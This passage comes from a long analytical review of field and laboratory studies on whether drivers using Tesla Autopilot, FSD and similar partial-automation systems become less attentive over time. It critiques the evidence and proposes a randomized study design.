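Despite that last increase, the drivers were probably watching the road almost as much as before. Their looks at the central screen fell by eight points over the same weeks, so the time they spent looking at the road and mirrors can have fallen by only about a point, unless their looks elsewhere changed a lot. In the first week they were learning an unfamiliar car that shows everything, including its speed, on that screen. By the fourth week they had stopped studying the screen and were looking at their phones, their passengers or the back seat instead.

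### What the drivers had learned

According to the abstract, drivers learned to respond to alerts more quickly, but the detailed results only partly support this. The average silent reminder lasted 3.45 seconds in the first week and 3.08 in the fourth. However, drivers whose hands were off the wheel when a reminder appeared took about as long to put a hand back in the fourth week (2.81 seconds) as in the first (2.77 seconds).

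The two results are compatible because a reminder ended when the car registered an input, not when a hand reached the wheel. Drivers nudged the wheel in two-thirds of cases and turned one of the small scroll wheels on it in 14%. In 3% of cases they nudged the steering wheel with a knee or another part of the body. They seem to have become better at giving the car an input it registered, but no faster at reaching for the wheel. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder in the fourth week than in the first.

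The 2019 paper had suggested that Tesla owners stayed alert because they had learned where Autopilot failed. The Model 3 drivers instead learned how long they had before the car sounded an alert. These two kinds of knowledge affect safety differently. A driver who knows that Autopilot handles a certain merge badly will watch for it, but knowing that the first tone won't sound for 15 seconds gives a driver time to text.

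The same recordings are also evidence of complacency, because the drivers gave up more of the physical work of driving and did other things more often as they drove more miles without incident. The evidence is weaker because they did not clearly spend less time looking at the road. The researchers also acknowledged that they could not separate growing trust in Autopilot from growing familiarity with the car.

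Reminders are a poor measure of attention. In 52% of the silent reminders with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began but wasn't turning it. Where drivers looked did not significantly predict whether a reminder would escalate, although the team had complete video for only 30 escalated cases. Escalation was less likely when drivers had two hands on the wheel and more likely when they were doing something other than driving.

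The reminders also drew drivers' eyes off the road. In the ten seconds before a silent reminder, drivers spent 77% of their time looking at the road and mirrors. That fell to 56% while the reminder was displayed, because they were looking at the screen.

The lockouts are hard to interpret. Most involved one person, whose lockouts must have fallen from at least five in the first week to at most one in the fourth. In eight of the nine lockouts where the video showed the driver's hands, they were on the wheel when the first reminder appeared. Those drivers may have been ignoring the reminders, or they may not have understood that they had to turn the wheel slightly as well as hold it. Three of the four people who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, so they had not understood the lockout.

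Annotators watched only each reminder and the ten seconds before and after it, so the study cannot show how attentive these drivers were over a whole trip, or whether they would have been more attentive driving manually. The cars also ran software from 2021 and 2022, before the recall in which Tesla promised more effective warnings.

### Three groups of Volvo drivers

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, did compare automation with manual driving. They lent a Volvo S90 to ten volunteers for four weeks each. Drivers could use Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that steers and controls speed, or adaptive cruise control, which controls only speed. The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. With adaptive cruise control, they were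 about as distracted as when driving manually, or less.

The result made news before the journal published it. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, there was little or no difference between the driving modes at first, but drivers were more than twice as likely to lose focus with Pilot Assist after a month as at the start. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020) quoted a more striking figure, that drivers used to the system were over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. (IIHS's first version of the study, also titled *Disengagement From Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, counted 20 volunteers because some drove a Range Rover Evoque.)

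The team then tested whether the pattern would recur. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the ten Volvo drivers together with 19 others. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. Volvo dealers had updated the cars' software twice during the trial, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B between the two, and group C after both. The researchers compared highway driving in the first two weeks with highway driving in the last two.

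The table shows the share of time drivers spent on tasks that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, working the car's controls, eating or grooming.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 2.6 |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 3.0 |
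| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 25.9 |

Groups A and B look like a clear case of complacency. At first they were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but within a month they were less careful. Group C was distracted from the beginning and hardly changed.

The last column is a reason for caution because it is based on so little use of Pilot Assist. In the driving that the researchers analysed from the final two weeks, the ten people in group A used it for about one hour in total, or six minutes each. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that hour, less than four minutes, in perhaps 20 separate stretches. The odds of driving hands-free were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 88. The earlier figure of 12 came from a previous version of the same data, so it probably depended on a similarly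 small number of minutes.

Group B's increase is no more reliable. Nearly all of it came from eating, grooming and similar tasks, which rose from 1.1% of the time to 24%. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 0.6 hours in those two weeks, so 24% is less than nine minutes, and a few meals could account for it. The drivers used their phones and the car's controls less, and they almost never took both hands off the wheel.

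Group C did more than four times as much driving with Pilot Assist as the other two groups combined, so its results deserve the most weight. In the first two weeks, its drivers' odds of doing a distracting task were 2.25 times as high with Pilot Assist as without it, a statistically significant difference. The difference in the last two weeks was smaller and not statistically significant. This is decent evidence that the drivers were more distracted when the car was steering, but not that weeks of experience made them more distracted.

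Group C may have differed for several reasons. The updated software kept steering in places where the older version had stopped, and the group drove more than twice as much as either of the others. The researchers also stressed the system's limits when training groups A and B, but its benefits when training group C. If the training was the cause, what a salesperson tells a customer on the first day could matter more than a month of uneventful driving. The study cannot show which difference was responsible, because all of these things changed together.

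### Studies that found little or no change

The largest of these field studies, by Russell and colleagues, found the least difference between driving with and without automation. In random clips, its 120 drivers were doing something else about as often with automation as without it. *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022) summarises further results from that work. Drivers spent about the same share of time with their eyes off the road with or without automation, and their off-road glances were about as long. The time they took to respond to a request to hold the wheel did not change over their four weeks with the car. Mueller and colleagues later found the same for the time drivers took to put a hand back on the wheel, so a month of practice probably does not change how quickly newcomers do this.

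Stapel and colleagues ran a study in the Netherlands in which ten people with almost no experience of partial automation drove a car for a month without it, then could use it for about two months. Three drove a Tesla Model S and seven drove a BMW. On highways, the Tesla drivers used partial automation 63% of the time and the BMW drivers 57%.

The design was good because it recorded the same people in the same cars before automation could have affected their habits, but the measure was weak. The team had hoped to infer where drivers were looking from their head position, but its software was right only 69% of the time, so the team instead measured how much drivers moved their heads from side to side. This movement was no different with automation than in the manual month, and it did not change as the weeks passed. Drivers can look from the road to a phone in their lap without turning their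 heads sideways, so the result rules out very little.

A smaller but more useful finding from Stapel and colleagues is that once drivers were free to use automation, they moved their heads more when they still drove manually than they had in the first month. The researchers took this as a sign that attention may be one reason people choose to drive manually. Perhaps drivers were taking over when there was more to look at, which is what the 2019 paper meant by knowing when to drive and when to supervise.

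If so, it complicates comparisons between automated and manual driving. Drivers switch automation on when the road is easy, which is also when it is easier to eat or do other things. Some of the extra distraction in the Volvos may therefore have come from easy road conditions rather than from Pilot Assist.

Cooper and colleagues (2023) tried to deal with this by adding experimental control to everyday driving. Participants commuted for six to eight weeks in one of five models with partial automation. The researchers used several control conditions to account for differences in roads and traffic. They found that automation did not by itself make drivers more tired or fidgety. People tended to use it when the driving was undemanding and they were already at risk of fatigue. This does not contradict the Volvo results, which concern distraction rather than fatigue. But it shows how researchers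 making a simple comparison could blame automation for fatigue that was already likely.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* describes an experiment from the same project. Drivers did a detection response task, which involves reacting repeatedly to a simple signal while driving. Slow reactions suggest that driving is taking up more mental capacity. The task indicated a higher workload with partial automation than without it. The foundation suggests that drivers may pay more attention to their surroundings when they supervise the system. That is possible, but the higher workload could also come from the effort of working out what an unfamiliar system is about to do. Participants may also supervise more conscientiously in an experiment than they would on the way to work.

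### Long looks away on an ordinary commute

Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, looked for the lapses in attention that matter most, which average figures can hide. Ten people drove a Tesla Model S for a week on their usual commute, along a busy interstate, with instructions to use Autopilot. The study had funding from a Toyota safety research centre.

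Drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their longest single looks away from the road were longer, and so were their longest series of looks away separated by only brief looks at the road. Gaspar and Carney concluded that drivers may be more willing to take unusually long looks away when the car is steering.

This matches what the MIT team saw in Tesla owners, whose long looks at the lap and screen increased more than their average ones. The one-week study of ten drivers shows that the habit can appear within days, but not how it develops. Russell and colleagues found no such difference in a far larger group. Their clips lasted only 15 seconds each, which makes long clusters of glances harder to detect, and only two of their ten cars were Teslas.

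### Owners and newcomers

In *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, a 2019 report for the AAA Foundation, Virginia Tech researchers Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich compared recordings of newcomers and experienced owners from the Washington, DC, area. The newcomers were apparently the same 120 borrowers whom Russell and colleagues had studied. The 30 owners, 12 of them in Teslas, drove their own cars for about a year. They said at the outset that they knew and trusted their systems.

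Owners had 1.8 times the odds of doing another task with their eyes or hands when automation was steering and controlling speed as when it was available but off. If they did such tasks in 30% of manual clips, for example, they would do them in about 44% of automated ones. With automation on, they also looked away from the driving more often and for longer. Newcomers, by contrast, were more likely to do other things and take their eyes off the road when driving manually.

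Dunn and colleagues proposed three phases to explain this. In a novelty phase, drivers test the system and don't yet trust it. Their trust then grows, and they may rely on the system too much. Finally, experienced users may become drowsy or inattentive because they have too little to do. The researchers called the 2019 MIT result surprising and preliminary, since Tesla owners with months of experience should have been well past the novelty phase.

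The model is plausible and fits groups A and B in the Volvo trial, but the report includes no driver who was followed from one phase to the next. Owners had chosen and paid for their cars, while newcomers had gone through a check of their driving history and 90 minutes of training. Several of the owners' cars only nudged the driver back from the edge of the lane, which is not strictly partial automation. The researchers also matched each of the owners' automated clips with a manual clip from the same driver at a similar speed and time of day, but did not do this for the newcomers. Because of these differences, they analysed the owners' and newcomers' data separately.

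Some of the report's other results don't fit the model. Drowsiness should be worst among experienced users, but 0.6% of the owners' trips showed signs of it, compared with 5.4% of the newcomers' clips with full automation on. The newcomers were more likely to break the speed limit by a wide margin with automation on (19% of clips) than with none (16%). Among the owners, lapses of judgement, most of them probably speeding, were less common with automation on (11%) than without it (17.5%). If experience simply made people careless, the owners should have done worse on both counts.

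The matched clips are still the best evidence here about long-term users of these systems, because they compare each driver with themselves in similar conditions. *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement*, by Noble and colleagues (2021), similarly found that 19 drivers looked away from the road for longer with automation on and were more likely to browse on their phones. However, these drivers came from the same Virginia Tech project as the owners, so the study does not independently confirm the result.

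### How quickly drivers took back control

The findings above concern what drivers do while nothing is happening, whereas the 2019 finding concerned how they responded when something happened. The closest study to it is *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving* (Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, 2023), which timed how 14 Cadillac drivers reacted when Super Cruise told them to take over. Super Cruise lets people drive without their hands on the wheel and uses a camera to check that they are facing the road.

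The researchers analysed the 187 of 265 requests in which they could see the driver's eyes and hands and the system had been on for at least ten seconds. Before the request, drivers had no hands on the wheel 78% of the time. They took 2.4 seconds on average to resume steering if their hands were off the wheel and 1.8 seconds if at least one hand was on it.

At 65 mph, a car travels about 57 feet in the extra 0.6 seconds. The delay was probably harmless in most of these cases, because Super Cruise keeps steering until the driver does, and most requests came in daylight on dry roads. It would matter more with a system that stopped steering immediately.

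Most drivers had a hand on the wheel within about 1.5 seconds, but their eyes took much longer to return to the road. The median share of glances at the road fell from 91% in the ten seconds before the request to 69% in the ten seconds after it, as drivers looked at the instrument panel to find out what had happened. Their eyes began to return to the road as usual only after 6.1 seconds. The silent reminders in the Model 3 had a similar effect.

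Taking over quickly is therefore weak evidence that the driver knows what is happening on the road. In the 2019 data, this applies most directly to the 47 cases in which the car seems to have handed back control, because in the others drivers had no message to read.

The response times also add to the doubt about when the 2019 annotators started timing. Drivers who already had a hand on the wheel still took an average of 1.8 seconds to respond to an explicit request from Super Cruise, longer than the one-second limit the annotators reportedly used. The comparison is rough, because a driver may well react faster to a car drifting into their lane than to a light on the steering wheel.

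### The studies side by side

The table leaves out Cooper and colleagues, who measured fatigue and restlessness rather than attention to the road.

| Study | Car | Drivers and time | Experience | What it measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | Tesla Model 3, 2020 | 14, one month | None | Attention and response, around reminders | Earlier weeks | More hands-free driving and other activities, fewer escalations |
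| Reagan and colleagues | Volvo S90 | 29 in three groups, four weeks | Mostly none | Attention: distracting tasks, hands | Manual driving and earlier weeks | More distraction with automation; it grew in two groups |
| Gaspar and Carney | Tesla Model S | 10, one week | Unclear | Attention: glances | Driving without Autopilot | Longer looks away |
| Gershon and colleagues | Cadillac CT6 | 14, one month | 90 minutes of training | Response: time to take over, glances | The seconds before the request | Slower with hands off; eyes recovered late |
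| Russell and colleagues | Five models | 120, four weeks | Little or none | Attention and response | Manual driving and earlier weeks | Little or no difference |
| Dunn and colleagues, owners | Own cars, 12 of 30 Teslas | 30, about a year | Experienced | Attention: tasks, glances | Matched manual driving | More distraction |
| Stapel and colleagues | Tesla Model S, BMW 540i | 10, three months | Almost none | Attention: head movement | A month of manual driving | No clear change |

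Nearly all of these studies are limited by small samples. Apart from the 120 newcomers, each group had 30 drivers or fewer. All the drivers were volunteers who knew about the cameras, as in the 2019 study. Most also drove someone else's car, which may have made them more careful with it.

None of these teams asked annotators to judge whether drivers had responded in time to road hazards, so nobody has confirmed or refuted the 2019 count of late responses. The teams that measured response timed it from an alert. An alert has an exact starting time, which the 2019 annotators lacked, and it occurs whether or not the driver has noticed anything. But it also prompts the driver to act, and drivers get no such prompt when Autopilot fails to detect a stopped car. No study in the table measured how long drivers took to notice a stopped car that Autopilot had missed.

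They don't cover Tesla's newer system either. NHTSA has begun a study that does, described in *Field Data Collection with Consumer Available Driver Support Systems* by Fincannon and Weaver. The study includes a 2023 Model 3 with Full Self-Driving, now sold as FSD (Supervised), alongside cars from Toyota, Honda, Ford, Subaru and Kia. The agency plans to share the data with other researchers.

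## Do drivers watch less closely as the system fails less often?

The drivers in the 2019 paper supervised a system that often needed help. Most of their cars had the first generation of Autopilot hardware. In daylight, they took over in a tricky situation once every 9.2 miles on Autopilot, or about every nine minutes at 60 mph. Tesla's current system for customers also handles city streets and, according to the company, needs help from the driver far less often. If frequent trouble kept the 2019 drivers alert, the finding may not apply to today's cars, even if it was right for the cars studied.

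### Exploration and imperfection

Fridman and his co-authors offered two explanations for their result. One, which they called "exploration", was that drivers tried Autopilot in many places, including some it was not designed for, and so found out where it failed. The other, "imperfection", was that tricky situations came up so often that drivers never learned to trust the system too much. They thought imperfection might be the more important explanation. In a passage quoted in *FSD email from Tesla (April 5, 2019)*, they wrote that "perfect may be the enemy of good", and that a successful system might be far from perfect as long as it made its imperfections clear to the driver.

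Within a week of Autopilot's release, some owners were taking their hands off the wheel to see how far the car would go, according to MIT Technology Review's *Drivers Push Tesla’s Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015).

If drivers stay alert because they have learned the system's limits, experienced owners should supervise better than newcomers, at least until an update changes those limits. But if drivers stay alert because the system keeps failing, they should relax as failures become rarer, even if they know its limits well.

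But exploration also depends on failures, because drivers can't learn about a weakness they never meet. A driver who meets one tricky situation every 9.2 miles will meet about 109 in the first 1,000 miles. If a system needed help only once every 10,000 miles, the driver would have about a 10% chance of meeting even one over the same distance. Both explanations therefore predict that drivers would supervise a much better system less carefully.

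The paper's critics also expected functional vigilance to decline. Niedermeyer argued in The Drive that this would happen as updates improved Autopilot and drivers grew used to it. The forum member who posted the long extracts thought the study had little bearing on a highly reliable system, which they considered the most dangerous kind for humans to monitor. In The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* (2024), Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who has studied automation since the 1980s, compared its effect on attention to "giving people a sedative".

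### What the 9.2-mile rate measures

The rate counts takeovers in scenes that annotators called tricky, not Autopilot's failures. Drivers made nine-tenths of these takeovers before any difficulty had developed, and Autopilot might have handled many of the scenes. A nervous driver takes over more often, which makes the same system look less reliable. The MIT researchers wrote that the rate of tricky situations "led to" the drivers' vigilance, but vigilant drivers would also have produced a high rate.

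An average also doesn't show how much the roads differed. *Car and Driver* magazine's testers had to intervene 29 times on a 50-mile loop with an early Autopilot, or once every 1.7 miles, according to The Truth About Cars' *No Fixed Abode* (2016). The same article quotes an owner who was listening to an audiobook and not looking towards a danger until the car sounded its warning and swerved. Autopilot was very imperfect then, but that owner had evidently driven enough easy miles to stop worrying about it.

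The MIT team could have tested the imperfection hypothesis with its own recordings. Some drivers must have met tricky situations much less often than others, and Tesla updated the software repeatedly during the study. If imperfection kept people alert, drivers who met fewer tricky situations should have taken over later, and so should the same driver after an update that fixed a common fault. The time between takeover and hazard could have shown this, but a count of late responses couldn't, because it was zero for everyone. Neither the abstract nor the forum extracts include such a comparison.

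### What laboratory experiments found about reliability

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on this question. People without pilot training did a simplified set of cockpit tasks in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others.

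With constant reliability, participants caught only about a third of the malfunctions that the routine missed. With changing reliability, they caught about four-fifths.

This counts against the simple form of the imperfection hypothesis, that frequent failures keep people alert. Even the better of the two constant routines missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, more often than the 2019 drivers took over in tricky situations, and people still became complacent. Uneven performance seems to have mattered more than frequent failure. That may still help to explain the MIT result, since Autopilot was good on an open highway and bad at certain exits, and its behaviour changed with each update.

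The experimenters also tested people who had nothing to do except watch the gauges. These people caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the routine was. People became complacent when they had other work to do at the same time. Drivers using Autopilot are supposed to watch only the road, but they may also look at a phone.

Rare failures are harder to catch. Undark's *The Real Flaw in Tesla’s Autopilot* describes an early flight-simulation study in which people were more likely to notice an automation failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten.

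The MIT paper also cited a reliability threshold of about 70%, which Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* by combining the results of earlier experiments. According to the MIT paper, most people stop relying on a system that is less reliable than this. But Wickens and Dixon compared performance, and found that below roughly 70%, people did worse with the automation than without it. That doesn't show that people stop relying on it, because someone can go on relying on a bad aid. The MIT paper acknowledged that some people do, and that a researcher named May had found complacency even when reliability was low.

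The threshold is of little use for judging Autopilot. The MIT authors gave it a standard error of 14 percentage points, so a 95% interval would run from about 43% to 97%. It also applies to systems that make separate yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a gauge is faulty, and driving doesn't divide naturally into such judgements. If each tricky situation (one every 9.2 minutes) counts as a failure, Autopilot was 89% reliable when scored by the minute and 99.8% when scored by the second.

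Experimenters often make the automation fail every few minutes, or every half hour, because they need data quickly. In real systems, the authors noted, anomalies may come once in two weeks or less often. Autopilot's nine-minute interval fell within the laboratory range, so old experiments are reasonably relevant to the cars of 2016 to 2018. But an experiment lasting a few hours can't reproduce two weeks in which nothing goes wrong, and the evidence is thinnest for systems that rarely fail, which worry the critics most. In aviation, Transport Canada's *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation* still lists as an open question whether high reliability breeds complacency or low reliability helps to maintain vigilance.

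### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver followed another car for about 30 minutes while supervising automation that made no mistakes. The car in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to act because the automation would not.

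Some drivers received reminders to supervise, which kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers also explicitly told drivers about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be from 19% to 39%. The researchers concluded that these drivers had seen the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it.

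An annotator coding glances would have scored those 21 drivers as attentive until the moment of impact, and a cabin camera tracking their gaze would not have triggered a warning. The time a driver spends looking at the road therefore tends to overstate readiness to act. The MIT team's glance data showed owners' attention falling as soon as they switched Autopilot on, but would have missed any further loss among drivers who were looking ahead and had stopped expecting to intervene.

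The 2019 paper's measure was better in this respect because it recorded what drivers did. A driver who watched a stopped car ahead and waited for Autopilot to brake would have counted as late, but only if the episode ended in a disengagement.

The experiment fits the idea that drivers learn to wait for the car to act when it performs flawlessly, but it had no comparison group whose car made mistakes. It is stronger evidence that instructions are not enough, since more than a quarter of drivers were unprepared even after a clear explanation. The MIT researchers had hoped that an imperfect system could stay safe by communicating its imperfections. Drivers may learn something from seeing the car fail that they don't learn from an explanation.

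### Can less attention still mean fewer crashes?

Even if drivers do relax as the system improves, the roads may still become safer. What matters is how many of the system's failures the driver also misses:

missed failures per mile = f × m

where f is the number of failures per mile that need the driver, and m is the share of them that the driver misses. Here is an invented example in which m rises as f falls.

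| The system needs the driver once every | The driver misses | Missed failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 100 miles | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 miles | 1 in 5 | 200 |
| 10,000 miles | 1 in 2 | 50 |

Making the system more reliable increases the danger whenever the share of failures that drivers miss grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. That share can't exceed 100%, so a system that fails rarely enough is safe even if the driver is asleep. The danger would then be greatest at some intermediate level of reliability. Nobody has measured the share of failures that drivers miss for any version of Tesla's software, so it is unclear where the current version falls, or whether the real figures have such a peak at all.

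Tesla's own safety figures can't answer this, because a collision rate depends on both how often the system fails and how closely the driver watches. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) collects these figures. In an October 2026 report, Tesla counted 6.0 million miles per major collision with FSD (Supervised) on, against 2.0 million for Teslas driven manually with their active safety features on. Nobody has independently audited these numbers, but if they are right and the roads were comparable, the car and driver together crashed about a third as often with FSD on. Drivers could still have become much less attentive over the same period without the collision rate showing it.

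Tesla began releasing version 15 of the software on 21 November 2026 and claimed that it had improved the rate of "critical interventions" 25-fold. It has not defined a critical intervention or said what baseline it used. If the previous version needed one every 500 miles, the new one would need one every 12,500 miles, about a year of driving for many Americans. Phil Duan, who works on self-driving at Tesla, said that the difference is hard to notice on a single drive and appears only over millions of miles. An individual driver will therefore never see most of the improvement. If drivers stay alert because they experience failures, most of the loss of alertness may come earlier, when a system goes from failing every day to failing every few months.

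### From the steering wheel to the cabin camera

Tesla also changed how it checks on drivers. During the MIT recordings, Autopilot relied on sensing the driver's force on the steering wheel. By 2021 Tesla was describing a cabin camera that could detect inattention and sound an alert, according to *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds*, though many cars still relied on wheel force. The December 2023 recall added more alerts. InsideEVs' *Man Goes On Road Trip In Tesla* also mentions a "strike" system that Tesla introduced.

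Tesla switched to camera monitoring for FSD (Supervised) in the United States in 2024, and drivers there have since been able to keep their hands off the wheel at any speed, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, which summarises reporting by Electrek. Missy Cummings, who had called the 2019 study "deeply flawed", objects to hands-free driving in any maker's assisted car. It "promotes you into complacency", she said in George Mason University's *From ChatGPT to Tesla’s Autopilot* (2023).

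The position on phones is less clear. Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla would in effect allow texting with FSD on within a month or two. A month later, when an owner asked about texting with version 14.2.1, he replied that it depended on the traffic. Texting at the wheel is illegal in 49 states, and UA.News notes that Tesla's terms still make the driver responsible for the car. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Tesla's support pages also require the driver to watch the road and warn that no feature replaces an attentive person. By late 2026, an American driver could take both hands off the wheel but had no general permission to use a phone, even if the system allowed it in practice.

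According to Tesla Mag's *FSD V15*, which translates the release notes, the driver-monitoring camera in version 15 now also works for drivers in sunglasses and caps, and the checks are less strict in the faster driving profiles. Relaxing the checks in those profiles is odd from a safety point of view, because a driver has less time to notice a hazard at higher speed.

European regulators have been stricter. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, has allowed hands-free use since April 2026 on condition that drivers stay attentive and fully responsible. On 16 November the RDW approved an update with tighter rules. The car warns a distracted driver earlier, and it can record a full violation at once if the driver looks away during a manoeuvre. Above 130 km/h, where the law permits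 such speeds, drivers must hold the wheel. Playtech's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa* notes that Tesla now uses the same kind of camera to enforce different rules on the two continents.

### What users say about their own supervision

*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* reports interviews with 103 users. Of these, 82% used both standard Autopilot and the newer FSD Beta, since renamed FSD (Supervised), and the rest had only Autopilot. Some said they switched the system off because they expected it to fail, or because they were on an unfamiliar road and didn't trust it there. Some said that after a new release they used it for short periods to test its limits, and others stopped using it for a while because of bugs.

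These accounts support the exploration hypothesis. They also show that drivers' knowledge of the system's limits goes out of date with each release, and that at least some drivers know this and test the car again.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited through Reddit, Discord, Tesla forums and similar places. The interviewees were 91% male, and 30% were engineers. People who join a forum to discuss software releases are probably much more likely than other owners to test each one. The researchers listed any reason that interviewees mentioned at least five times, which is sensible for compiling a list but gives a poor estimate of how common each reason is.

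In IIHS's survey *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 42% of regular Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The figure was 53% for Cadillac's Super Cruise and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. These differences may not mean that people relax more with better systems, because the brands also differ in their customers, their marketing and whether they allow hands-free driving. The survey also recorded only what people were willing to say, and feeling comfortable doesn't show that a driver missed anything.

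### Why before-and-after comparisons can't settle it

If MIT repeated its 2019 study with new Teslas and found that drivers looked away twice as much, the result would be important for safety. But it would not show that better software caused the increase, because too much else has changed since 2018.

| What changed | The 2019 paper's cars | FSD (Supervised) in late 2026 | Likely effect on watching the road |
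|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | A tricky takeover every 9.2 daytime miles | Much better, by Tesla's undefined measures | Less, if the prediction is right |
| Monitoring | Force on the wheel | Cabin camera, no hands needed in the US | More looking ahead, less readiness to steer |
| Users | Early owners who volunteered | A far broader group of subscribers | Unclear |
| Roads | Mostly highways | City streets as well | Probably more |

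The users have changed more than it may seem. FSD (Supervised) costs $99 a month in the United States, half its price before April 2024, and Tesla has stopped selling it outright, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. People with no interest in how it works can now try it for a month. Tesla has also advertised it with a 93-year-old driver, and Osmonbekov quotes lawyers who doubt that people with slower reactions or poorer sight can supervise it well. If such drivers missed more hazards, the reason could be their age rather than complacency.

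People also use the newer system differently. Some owners have it on for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). That figure is not directly comparable with the 2019 data, in which the whole group averaged 34.8% of miles with the system on. But the 2019 drivers could show good judgement by choosing when to drive manually, while someone who leaves the system on from door to door rarely makes that choice.

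Comparing the same drivers before and after a single update would rule out changes in who uses the system, but it might not isolate the effect of fewer failures. Version 15, which is supposed to reduce failures, also makes the camera less strict for people who choose the faster profiles. If those drivers looked at their phones more after the update, either change could be responsible. Reagan and colleagues had this problem on a smaller scale with their Volvo drivers, whose training changed along with the software.

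A comparison of the Netherlands with California wouldn't isolate the effect of monitoring either, since the roads and drivers also differ. The RDW receives monthly reports on the system and says it has not had to intervene over any significant incident since April, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). But incident reports can't show how many hazards drivers missed when the car handled them safely.

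### A study that could separate the causes

The most direct solution is to assign the software at random. Tesla already releases updates in waves, so it could randomly choose which volunteers get a more reliable version first. It could separately assign half of each group to strict camera monitoring and the rest to standard monitoring. The four resulting groups would have similar drivers on similar roads, and each would keep its settings for several months so that trust had time to build. Every driver would use software that Tesla considered fit for release, so the researchers would not have to deliberately make anyone's car worse.

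The researchers would measure what share of hazards drivers missed. Annotators would first mark the hazards on the road video without knowing which software the car had. The outcome should not depend on takeovers, because a better system will produce fewer of them whether or not the driver is watching.

About 100 drivers might be enough to detect an effect of reliability. If drivers missed 10% of hazards with the less reliable software and 15% with the more reliable one, and each miss were independent, a study would need about 680 hazards in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But drivers who miss one hazard tend to miss others. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between one driver's results, the number rises to about 2,350 hazards, or 47 drivers per condition if each driver meets 50 hazards. The same drivers could be used to test the effect of strict monitoring,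 because half of each software group would have it. Testing whether strict monitoring cancels the effect of reliability would take roughly four times as many drivers.

Measuring glances would still miss drivers who look at an obstacle but wait for the car to stop. To identify them, the researchers could bring everyone to a test track at the end and repeat Victor and colleagues' surprise once, with a soft dummy in place of a real car. Each driver would provide only one result, so with 50 people per condition the test could detect only a large difference, such as 28% crashing in one group and 55% in the other. To detect smaller differences, they would need several hundred drivers or a way to repeat the surprise without drivers expecting it.
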